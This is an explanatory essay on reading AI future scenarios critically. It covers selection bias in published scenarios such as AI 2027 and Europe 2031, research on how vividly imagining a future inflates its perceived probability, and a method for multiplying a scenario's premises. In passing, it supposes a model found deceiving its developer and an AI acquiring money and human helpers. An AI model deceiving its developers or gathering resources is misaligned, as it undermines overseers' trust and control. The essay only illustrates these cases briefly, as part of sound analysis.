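# Reading AI scenarios critically when the available set is skewed

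## What AI scenarios are and why the published set is skewed

An AI scenario is a connected account of how artificial intelligence and the world around it could develop from the present to some future state. Planners at the oil company Shell made scenario planning prominent in the early 1970s, and organisations still use it in much the same way. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating the method, describes planners who write a small set of credible alternative futures and prepare a response to each. Since 2025, AI scenarios have also reached a large general readership, and many people now get their picture of where the technology could lead from a handful of popular stories.

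Those few scenarios are a poor sample of what could happen. People imagine, write up and share some kinds of future far more readily than others, so the published scenarios reflect writers' and audiences' habits as well as AI's prospects. Readers can correct for this skew but risk overcorrecting.

### Terms

A *scenario* is a story about the future, such as one in which a company automates its own research in 2027 and soon afterwards builds superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything). A *forecast* carries a probability or a range, so that people can score it against later events. For example, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was an even chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews several methods,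 including this survey.

A *premise* is something a scenario needs to be true for its later events to follow. In a story where AI progress stalls, the premise may be that developers run out of good training data. A *branch* is one of the ways events could go from a given point. If a company discovers that its best model has been deceiving it, halting the project is one branch and continuing is another.

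*Conditional probability*, written P(A|B), is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, the probability that most office jobs disappear by 2035 may be high given that AI can do a month of office work unaided by 2030, even if AI is unlikely to be able to do that by then. A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a class of comparable past cases, called the reference class. One example is the share of past AI benchmarks that models had nearly solved within two years of release.

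### What the authors wanted

Two scenarios can look alike, with dated episodes, a crisis and an ending, even though their authors wrote them for quite different purposes. Authors usually state their purpose, which is worth finding first.

Some scenarios try to predict what will happen. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a race between American and Chinese AI developers, with two possible endings. The team wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and denied that the story was a recommendation. But the title is misleading. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been their mode, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can). Their medians were somewhat later,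 so they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it.

Other scenarios are published in sets that explore a range of futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five in July 2025 under the title *The future of AI*. They run from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, and each has a list of assumptions and two endings. CFG chose them partly for their diversity and power to provoke thought. It wanted to clarify how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, and to let policymakers test a policy against several futures at once. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), similarly presents five contrasting narratives built from six uncertainties. Being one of five scenarios does not give a story a 20 per cent chance of happening. Such a set also doesn't cover every possibility.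 CFG leaves out a business-as-usual future, arguing that there is no such future because even existing AI will change work and institutions. That argument may well be sound, but a reader who takes the five scenarios as the full range has accepted it without noticing.

Other scenarios warn or recommend. *Europe 2031* (2026), by a group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors that includes Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, follows a European Commission official as the continent declines into dependence on American and Chinese AI. The group wrote that they did not mean the storyline as a prediction, and called the work an attempt to "shake the continent into action". A co-author wrote in a post, Dadalogue's *Europe 2031*, that the aim was to make the consequences of inaction "very concrete".

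A month later, on 9 July 2026 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario it would like to see happen. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though plausible enough to aim for, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices governments would make. Someone who saw only the two titles could easily conclude that the group had moved its forecast back by thirteen years.

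None of these purposes requires an author to write about futures in proportion to their probability. Sarma and colleagues advise planners against doing so. They recommend scenarios that are plausible, consequential and not yet well prepared for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is good advice for planners, but it means that a well-chosen planning set will contain more trouble than the future probably will.

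### From possible futures to a reader's list

Published scenarios cover only futures that somebody has imagined. *Polyscene* notes that a planning workshop considers a limited number of factors and ends with three to five narratives, leaving the rest unexplored. The choice of starting point narrows the set further. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project describes more than 30 rounds of a role-playing exercise on the development of AGI, with outcomes ranging from an AI that follows human intentions to a third world war. Every round opened in April 2027, when an American company had a superhuman coder and China had a stolen copy. The team chose that moment because it was the last point in their story that felt close to a robust prediction, but it meant that no round could explore a world in which the superhuman coder never arrived. Who imagines the scenarios also matters. *Selection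 bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, points out that people are more likely to enter AI research, and especially AGI research, if they expect it to succeed soon.

Next, the person has to think the future is worth writing about. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, ran a contest called *Superintelligence Imagined*, with a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000. It drew over 180 submissions. One of the criteria was that a work effectively convey the risks of superintelligence, so an author whose story had harmless superintelligence, or none at all, had little reason to enter. Money can also encourage other kinds of scenarios. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*. In response, *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) described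 a future with serious dangers but no superintelligence.

The material must also make a readable story. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in an engaging style, and the *Europe 2031* group thanked the writer Tom Chivers for turning "a dry scenario into an engaging story". Chivers had Europe's decline to write about. A future in which AI spreads over twenty years through procurement rules and staff training might be just as probable, but it would give a storyteller very little material.

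Some futures that authors have already worked out reach readers late or not at all. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* and promised a sequel. OpenAI then hired him, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was not free to speculate much in public while he worked there. The sequel appeared only after he left. Authors also drop branches. A pre-release draft of *Europe 2031* contained the opening lines of a branch called "The Fight", in which European leaders adopt a serious AI strategy in time. The published site's summary mentions only Europe's decline and an epilogue set in 2034. The group behind the scenario may have had ordinary reasons for dropping the hopeful branch, since most of them worked on the project in their free time.

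Finally, people have to pass the story on. A reviewer who had once published a book of hypothetical disasters remarked, in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, that "ideas that scare people are sticky". What spreads also affects what people write next. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* went "mega viral" and that the team built on that success with another big scenario. The *Europe 2031* group named *AI 2027* as a major inspiration, and Juijn had reviewed drafts of it. CFG also consulted the *AI 2027* team. Because these works weren't produced independently, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

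Modest preferences at each stage compound. Suppose a dramatic future is twice as likely as a quiet one to get past each of the five filters. It is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times as likely to reach a reader. If the two futures were equally probable, the reader would meet about 32 dramatic stories for every quiet one. That ratio is the dramatic future's *writing rate* relative to the quiet one's, and the stories that reach readers are a *selected set*. The factor of two is invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real figures.

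### Measured evidence

Very few studies measure this skew. The closest to an estimate is AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (May 2015, last updated 2017), which compares the dates people gave for human-level AI in public statements with the dates they gave in surveys. Surveys should suffer less from selection, because answering takes little effort, is usually anonymous, and is what people do by default once asked. Public statements had earlier medians, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate".

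One mechanism behind the gap works even if nobody exaggerates. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the other five will have no reason to. Anyone who collects predictions from the ten books will find a median in the 2020s, although the authors' median belief is 2050.

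This evidence is old, and because it concerns dates, it does not show whether writers favour catastrophe over muddling through, or races over treaties. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenario methods, but it catalogued their methods, objectives and participants, not the futures they depicted. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is more relevant. It examines writing by people who fear extinction from AI, people who want to accelerate AI and critics of the industry, and finds that all three groups present the technology's path as predetermined. If so, the neglected futures are those in which ordinary political choices steer AI. However, that finding is based on a qualitative reading, not a count, and *AI 2040* does not fit it, because its whole plot depends on a decision by two governments. Nobody appears to have counted the published AI scenarios by outcome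 or speed and compared the totals with any benchmark.

Selection explains why some people are heard more than others, so even a well-measured skew would not show that the over-represented view is wrong. Public statements gave earlier dates than surveyed experts did, but surveyed experts have since moved towards earlier dates themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

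### Readers and sceptics

The audience is large and includes powerful people. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that within weeks of release, *AI 2027* had drawn almost a million visitors to its website and one interview with two of its authors had 166,000 views. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Kokotajlo. Six days later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, the US vice president told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

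Vance did not name the paper, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange in *AI #117*, takes it to be *AI 2027*, and the timing fits. Vance had read the paper but still expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy. Asked whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Gizmodo, citing the *Guardian*, reported that members of the European Parliament had read *Europe 2031* and that it had informed unofficial British–German talks. A scenario by Citrini Research about white-collar unemployment had earlier moved share prices.

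In *AI 2027*, *Europe 2031* and *AI 2040*, AI advances fast unless governments hold it back. A scenario in which progress simply stalled had little chance of joining this list, however probable it was, so its absence is very weak evidence against it. Some readers will still treat the list as a representative sample, and because all three scenarios share this pattern, it will seem almost certain to them.

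Adding the sceptics leaves the sample skewed, because selection also shapes their writing, much of which replies to other people's scenarios. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* opens with Alexander's remark that a lot of blogging is reactive. Lunt then gives his own predictions because he thought those in *AI 2027* were "way off". In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that *AI 2027* offers "no serious analysis of alternative scenarios at all". This is a fair complaint about the published story, which has two endings from roughly the same premises, but it is less fair to the team, which had gamed out many others.

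Sceptical advice on how to read scenarios can also be skewed. In AI and Faith's *A Guide to Reading AI Speculative Pieces*, the data scientist Micah Melling warns readers about histories of AI that leave out its plateaus and failures, but not about sceptical histories that leave out its successes. He also assumes from the start that existing methods will not give AI robust continual learning.

The skew affects scenarios between the extremes most. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project says the public sees it as the "AI will be fast" team and its best-known critics as the "AI will be slow" team, a division it calls "not quite that simple". The dispute over *Europe 2031* also covers possible futures unevenly. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* spends only a sentence or two on a future in which access to the newest American models hardly matters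 because advances leak quickly into cheaper replicas. The future in which European regulation works, however, has a full-length treatment in *Brussels 2031*, a satire.

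## How vivid reading changes probability estimates

People tend to judge an event more likely after picturing it, even if they have learned nothing new about it. AI scenarios describe events in detail, which helps readers picture them, so readers' estimates can rise without evidence to justify the change. The dramatic futures that writers favour are often also the easiest to picture, which adds to the effect of the skewed published set on those estimates.

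### From picturing to expecting

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Carroll asked some to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Students who had imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than the other students did. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who had imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. This may be because a game is easier to picture than a numerical record.

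Carroll's explanation was the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025), a philosophy paper, describes the steps. Imagining an event makes similar events easier to imagine later. When people then judge how likely the event is, they try to think of an instance and notice how easily it comes. Unless they have a reason to discount that ease, they take it as a sign that the event is likely. This often works, because common events leave more memories. It misleads people here because an imagined event also becomes easy to recall, whether it was, in Carroll's words, "imaginary or real, inferred or observed, true or later discarded".

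Reading a vivid scenario can make its events seem more likely even to a reader who never mistakes it for fact. Rivadulla-Duró describes a 2014 experiment by Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo, who had people imagine an event and then timed them as they sorted sentences. Participants were quicker when sentences about the imagined event shared a response key with true sentences than with false ones, even though they knew the event had not happened. A reader who remembers throughout that *AI 2027* is a story may therefore still finish it thinking its events are more likely than before.

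Imagining an event can also affect what people do. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported that people who had pictured themselves winning a contest, or being arrested, came to think it more likely that this would happen to them. They also told some homeowners about the features of a cable television service and asked others to imagine using it. Weeks later, 47.4 per cent of those who had imagined using the service signed up, against 19.5 per cent of those who had only heard about it. The sign-ups don't show that imagining changed the homeowners' probability estimates, because they may just have come to like the idea of cable.

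Koehler offered a rival explanation in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of this research. Koehler argued that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true. While they do, they frame the question around it, weigh the evidence in its light and neglect the alternatives. On this view, a scenario need not be vivid to raise confidence. Even a dry report could do so if its readers have to assume that AI automates its own research in 2027 and then follow the consequences. Consistent with this, Carroll found no difference between students who only imagined a result and students who also had to explain it, as one would expect if assuming the result was enough.

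### Futures that are hard to picture

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) reports an experiment that is harder to explain with Koehler's account. People who imagined having a disease with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than people who had only read the description. When the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining the disease made it seem less likely. Most people find a headache easier to picture than an inflamed liver, for example. If assuming that something is true always raised confidence in it, imagining the disease should have made it seem more likely in both cases. People seem to have treated the difficulty of picturing the disease as evidence that they wouldn't catch it.

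Undramatic futures can seem less likely than they are because they are hard to picture. A reader who tries to imagine AI spreading slowly through hospitals and tax offices over twenty years may find that no scene comes to mind and conclude, without quite noticing, that such a future is improbable. The common advice to imagine a slower future as well could then backfire. It would work better if the reader had something definite to picture, such as one clinic in 2035 where the software can read every scan but a doctor must still sign each report. Even then, picturing several rival futures can raise the reader's probability estimates for all of them, as Philip Tetlock found when experts' probabilities for such futures added up to more than 100 per cent.

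Still, Sherman and colleagues studied diseases, so their finding may not carry over to AI scenarios. Some uneventful futures are also easy to imagine, such as a next year much like this one. Readers are most likely to underestimate futures that differ from the present in many small ways, because those are harder to picture.

Repetition also favours dramatic events. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, asked 30 Boston University students to list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. A student might have to imagine a scene with a friend and a phone at the baseball ground Fenway Park. Each student imagined 90 scenes, split equally between positive, negative and neutral, in 12.5 seconds each. The next day they imagined half the scenes three more times. After a ten-minute break, they went through all 90 again and rated how plausible each was as a future event,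 from 1 to 5.

| Kind of event | Mean plausibility, imagined once that day | Mean plausibility, imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increases for positive and negative events were statistically significant, but the increase for neutral events could easily have been due to chance. Neutral events had seemed more plausible than emotional ones at first, and repetition made the two seem about equally plausible. The initial gap probably had some basis. When 15 of the students estimated the mix of their daily experiences over the next five years, they expected 44 per cent to be neutral and only 18 per cent to be negative.

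The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease (0.42) and detail (0.38). The study had 30 participants and did not control these three factors separately, so the correlations cannot show which of them raised the plausibility ratings. The scenes became more detailed even though the researchers had told the students not to add anything. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, again found higher ratings for detail and plausibility when people had imagined an event often.

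Someone who reads *AI 2027*, watches an interview with its authors and then follows the arguments about it online will picture the same few events many times. By the third or fourth time, the reader may be learning very little, while the events still come to feel more plausible. Even if the reader encountered a dull future as often, it might not have the same effect.

### Absorption in a story

In these experiments people made up their own images on request, whereas a story's writer supplies the images and tries to hold the reader's attention. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories change beliefs through *transportation*, a state of absorption in the story that involves imagery, emotion and focused attention. They measured it with a questionnaire. According to OnFiction (2014), a blog on the psychology of fiction,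 11 items were general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four were about images from the particular story. One of the stories was "Murder in the Mall", which features a psychiatric patient. Readers who scored higher held more beliefs that agreed with the story and thought better of its protagonists.

Green and Brock first showed this link between absorption and belief with 97 people. The link alone does not show that absorption changed anyone's mind, since people who already agree with a story may find it easier to get lost in. But absorption could plausibly change minds by reducing resistance to persuasion, which Green and Appel (2024) list among its possible effects in a review of later research. If absorbed readers argue back less, they will think least critically during the most gripping passages, so it would make sense to check the story's claims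 after finishing it.

The average effect of stories is modest. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs consistent with it. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19. In a comparison of two equal groups, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. The average person who had read the story would then hold its beliefs more strongly than about 64 per cent of those who had not, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect. An effect of that size is worth correcting for, but it doesn't support the idea that one good story can convert most of its readers.

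### Two weeks later

A story's effect on beliefs can grow over time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) had 81 people read either a fictional story containing true and false statements about the real world or a control story. The false statements had a large effect on the beliefs of people tested straight after reading, and an even larger effect on those tested two weeks later.

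Appel and Richter found that participants were less certain of their beliefs than usual immediately after reading, but that their certainty returned to its normal level within two weeks. They concluded that readers had absorbed the story's claims into their general knowledge. If so, an AI scenario could have its greatest influence some time after the reader has stopped thinking about it. Incidental claims, such as how many chips a country has or how easily spies could steal a model, deserve particular care because readers rarely stop to dispute them and may later remember them as things they know.

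The evidence that the effect grows is weak because the study had only 81 participants and tested claims about existing facts rather than future events. There is better evidence that the effect lasts. Across dozens of experiments with radio, television and film, researchers could still detect the influence of stories weeks later, so time alone may not undo the effect of a scenario.

### Evidence from AI and policy risks

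Very little of this research concerns AI. The closest to a direct test is a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which randomly gave 111 people with AI expertise, mostly academic researchers, one of four readings. One came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the approach of superintelligence, which Field chose as a vivid near-future scenario. The others were a summary of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about technology in general by Bill Joy, and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

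Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario raised concern no more than the news article did. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to change. Some participants did resist the readings, and one, asked what was wrong with theirs, complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

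However, the study was too small to rule out an effect of ordinary size. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per piece if they were evenly divided. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, well over twice the average effect of stories on beliefs. Field compared answers before and after reading, which would have improved the odds somewhat, but the five-point scales were coarse. The excerpts took less than five minutes to read, nobody gave a probability, and Field did not follow up with the participants weeks later. The result is good evidence that a short excerpt does not transform experts' opinions, but much weaker evidence about what a newcomer will think after an evening reading *AI 2027*.

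Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a more receptive audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent another 35 discussing counterarguments with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

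The mean answer rose by 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The change depended heavily on what people had heard before:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
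| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

The drop among experts comes from just two people. The averages are also rough, because respondents chose among seven ranges and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. A move from 59 to 61 per cent would have counted as a 20-point change. Average confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little about the subject.

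The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question again straight after a persuasive speaker. The audience had also chosen to come, and its mean estimate before the talk was already three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 that did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. The audience heard a talk with live questions rather than reading a scenario. The speaker and the moderator reported the results themselves, although they published the unfavourable result for experts along with the rest.

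The higher confidence may mean that people had updated their beliefs rather than become confused, as Kestin and Soares interpret it, but people would probably also become more confident if a future had become easier to picture. The larger changes among newcomers are just as ambiguous, because newcomers had both the most to learn and the fewest competing pictures of the future.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments with proper control groups, on risks other than AI. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives with the help of a language model. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, one control group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the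 model to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy attitudes was less consistent. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the expert's story and 0.67 relative to unrelated writing. For science funding, the increases were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 increase was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. Participants who knew little about science funding did change their attitudes, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs.

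Nobody in these experiments estimated a probability, and people can feel close to a risk without thinking it probable. But across the three pieces of research, people's responses changed more when the subject was new to them. The Harvard newcomers and the people who had barely thought about satellites changed their responses a good deal, while Field's experts and the people familiar with science funding changed theirs little or not at all. Most readers of a popular AI scenario are probably closer to the newcomers.

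Noticing that a story is far-fetched may do little to stop it from influencing a reader. Attitudes changed most in the satellite experiment, even though the most common complaint about that exercise was that it was implausible. One participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". These complaints came from a minority, however, so the people who objected may have been the ones whose attitudes did not change. Specific details such as the 14-month wait helped some participants and put others off. Each added detail also makes the complete story less probable, and people who overlook this commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

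### Separating what was learned from what became easy to picture

Some changes of mind after reading a scenario are justified. Carroll had good reason to think that the students' predictions were biased, because picturing either candidate gave them no new information about the voters. But a published scenario usually contains facts and arguments as well as scenes. Even in the satellite experiment, some participants learned that their card payments and phones depended on satellites, which was a good reason to take the risk more seriously.

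People can learn things by imagining them. As Rivadulla-Duró notes, they can sensibly decide whether a sofa will fit through a doorway by rotating it in their heads. This works only if they have the sizes roughly right, and in a scenario the author chooses the equivalent assumptions. A reader who thought that an AI system could never get hold of money or human helpers should stop calling it impossible after reading a convincing account of how it could. But the account shows at most that this can happen, and the reader needs other evidence to decide how likely it is.

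An experiment could separate the effect of a scenario's information from the effect of its storytelling. Researchers would give one group an AI scenario, another a plain list of its facts and arguments, and a third an unrelated story. They would ask everyone for probabilities immediately and again two weeks later. Any difference between the list group and the unrelated-story group would come from the information, and any further difference between the scenario group and the list group would come from the storytelling. Neither Field nor Kestin and Soares made this comparison.

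In *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2007), some students imagined a scenario, relevant to their own lives, about cutting down on caffeinated soft drinks, while others only read it. Reported consumption fell from 11.1 drinks a week to 5.4 among those who imagined it, and from 10.0 to 7.0, a drop about half as large, among those who only read it. When asked what they had originally reported, those who had only read the scenario remembered 10.2 drinks, almost exactly right, but those who had imagined it remembered 4.9, less than half the true figure. The study concerned drinking habits rather than forecasts, but it gives readers a good reason to write down their estimates before they start a scenario, because afterwards they may sincerely believe they had held their new views all along.

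A reader can make a rough version of the same comparison alone. After finishing the scenario, they list everything in it that seems relevant to the question, in plain sentences with no characters, scenes or invented dates. They check the factual claims elsewhere and cross out whatever the author made up. For each remaining item that was new to them, they estimate the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An invented scene usually has a ratio of 1, which leaves the reader's estimate unchanged, because an author could have written it in either case.

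For example, a reader might put the chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2040 at 10 per cent before reading a scenario and 25 per cent afterwards. The only relevant fact that was new to them was that AI researchers' median forecast date for this became 13 years sooner between two surveys a year apart. The reader judges that such a change would be twice as likely if the 2040 prediction were true as if it were false. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. The new fact therefore accounts for about 8 of the 15 points, and the reader has given no reason for the other 7.

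Those 7 points may reflect a good argument that the reader has absorbed but cannot yet put into words. The calculation is also easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to keep the 25 per cent can choose a ratio of 3 and get exactly that. It helps to settle the ratios before looking at the size of the change, or to show the plain list to a friend who has not read the story and ask how much it would change their estimate. If the reader still cannot name a reason for the remaining points a week later, they should probably give most of them up.

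Estimates that fall need the same check. A funny, well-told account of a failed AI product can make stagnation just as easy to picture, and a reader who lowers an estimate from 25 per cent to 10 after enjoying one should also ask which of its facts were new.

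## Reading a scenario as a conditional claim

The plain list that a reader makes after finishing a scenario shows which facts were new, and it also helps show what would have to happen for the story to reach its ending. Taken literally, a scenario is only a claim that if certain things happen, others will probably follow. A reader can accept that claim and still think the ending unlikely, because the premises may be unlikely, though this is easy to forget while reading.

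### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit in writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. An author starts with a technology that might exist one day, moves to a consequence that demands attention now, and by the end of the sentence treats the technology as inevitable. In his most striking example, life extension, Nordmann accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he objects that some advocates went on to suggest that anyone who questions the research today is already complicit in murder, however remote its chances of success.

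He contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. People who hear that ask whether the trends will continue and what could stop them. Someone who reads that governments will have only months to react if AI automates its own research can likewise ask what would have to be true of today's systems for that to happen.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's criticism to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would need. The search for papers ended in September 2024, before *AI 2027* came out. The review examines how people argue for the risk, so it provides little evidence of how large the risk is.

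Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. That goes too far if it means ignoring everything improbable, because a 5 per cent chance of a terrible outcome can justify a lot of preparation. Armin Grunwald later argued in the same debate that speculation has a place in thinking about technology as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. For a reader of scenarios, that means estimating the probability that the "if" part of the claim comes true.

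### Why a good explanation makes an event seem likelier

A combination of two events can't be more probable than either event in it, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). Every future in which Russia invades Poland and America breaks off relations is also a future in which America breaks off relations. People who judge the combination more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how common this is. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. The great majority thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When the researchers told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

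Scenarios usually add causes rather than personality traits, and causes have the same effect. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

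Each group saw only one version, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody had a reason to read the shorter one as "a suspension without an invasion". Using separate groups does allow a more charitable explanation. Some forecasters may not have thought of Poland until the question mentioned it, and learning of a new route to a diplomatic break is a good reason to think a break more likely. They should then have raised their estimate for a break by any route to at least the estimate they gave for an invasion and a break together, but nobody asked them for that second estimate.

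Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect would be given its cause. If Russia invaded Poland, a break in relations would be quite likely, and this high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both events will happen. In related experiments about crimes, a motive raised the estimate most when it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely on its own and had not already come to mind. A skilled scenario writer looks for causes with these properties.

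People can make this error even when they compare the two statements directly. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought that a man picked from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29 per cent when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men. In a problem about dice, however, 76 per cent of students picked the correct argument when they saw it written beside the tempting one. Writing the ending beside the full story should therefore help, though Tversky and Kahneman found that a similar argument worked much less well in the Linda problem.

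They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge probability.

### Listing the premises and multiplying

The easiest way to find a scenario's premises is to start from the ending and work backwards, writing down what had to be true at each step. The reader then marks the premises the ending depends on. Names, dates and colourful episodes often don't matter. Stating each premise as broadly as the ending allows also helps. If a story features an American and a Chinese developer but the ending depends only on their rivalry, the premise is that two developers are rivals.

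Authors state some premises and leave others out, often because they haven't noticed them. A good way to find the missing premises is to look for people in the story who could have prevented the ending and ask why they didn't.

The reader then puts the premises in order and estimates each one *given that the earlier ones have come true*. For three premises, the calculation is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

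The conditions matter because whatever makes one premise true often makes the next more likely. For example, if AI able to do office work exists by 2030 because computing has become much cheaper, it will probably be affordable too, even if a reader might doubt that when considering affordability alone.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a story S leads towards a future in which a third of today's office jobs have gone by 2035. It has five premises:

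1. By 2030, AI can do a month of office work unaided.
2. It costs less than the staff it could replace.
3. Regulators and courts allow companies to use it this way.
4. Employers reorganise their work around it.
5. Demand for office work does not grow enough to make up the difference.

If a reader gives each of a scenario's five premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The scenario as a whole is therefore unlikely, even though each step seemed likely.

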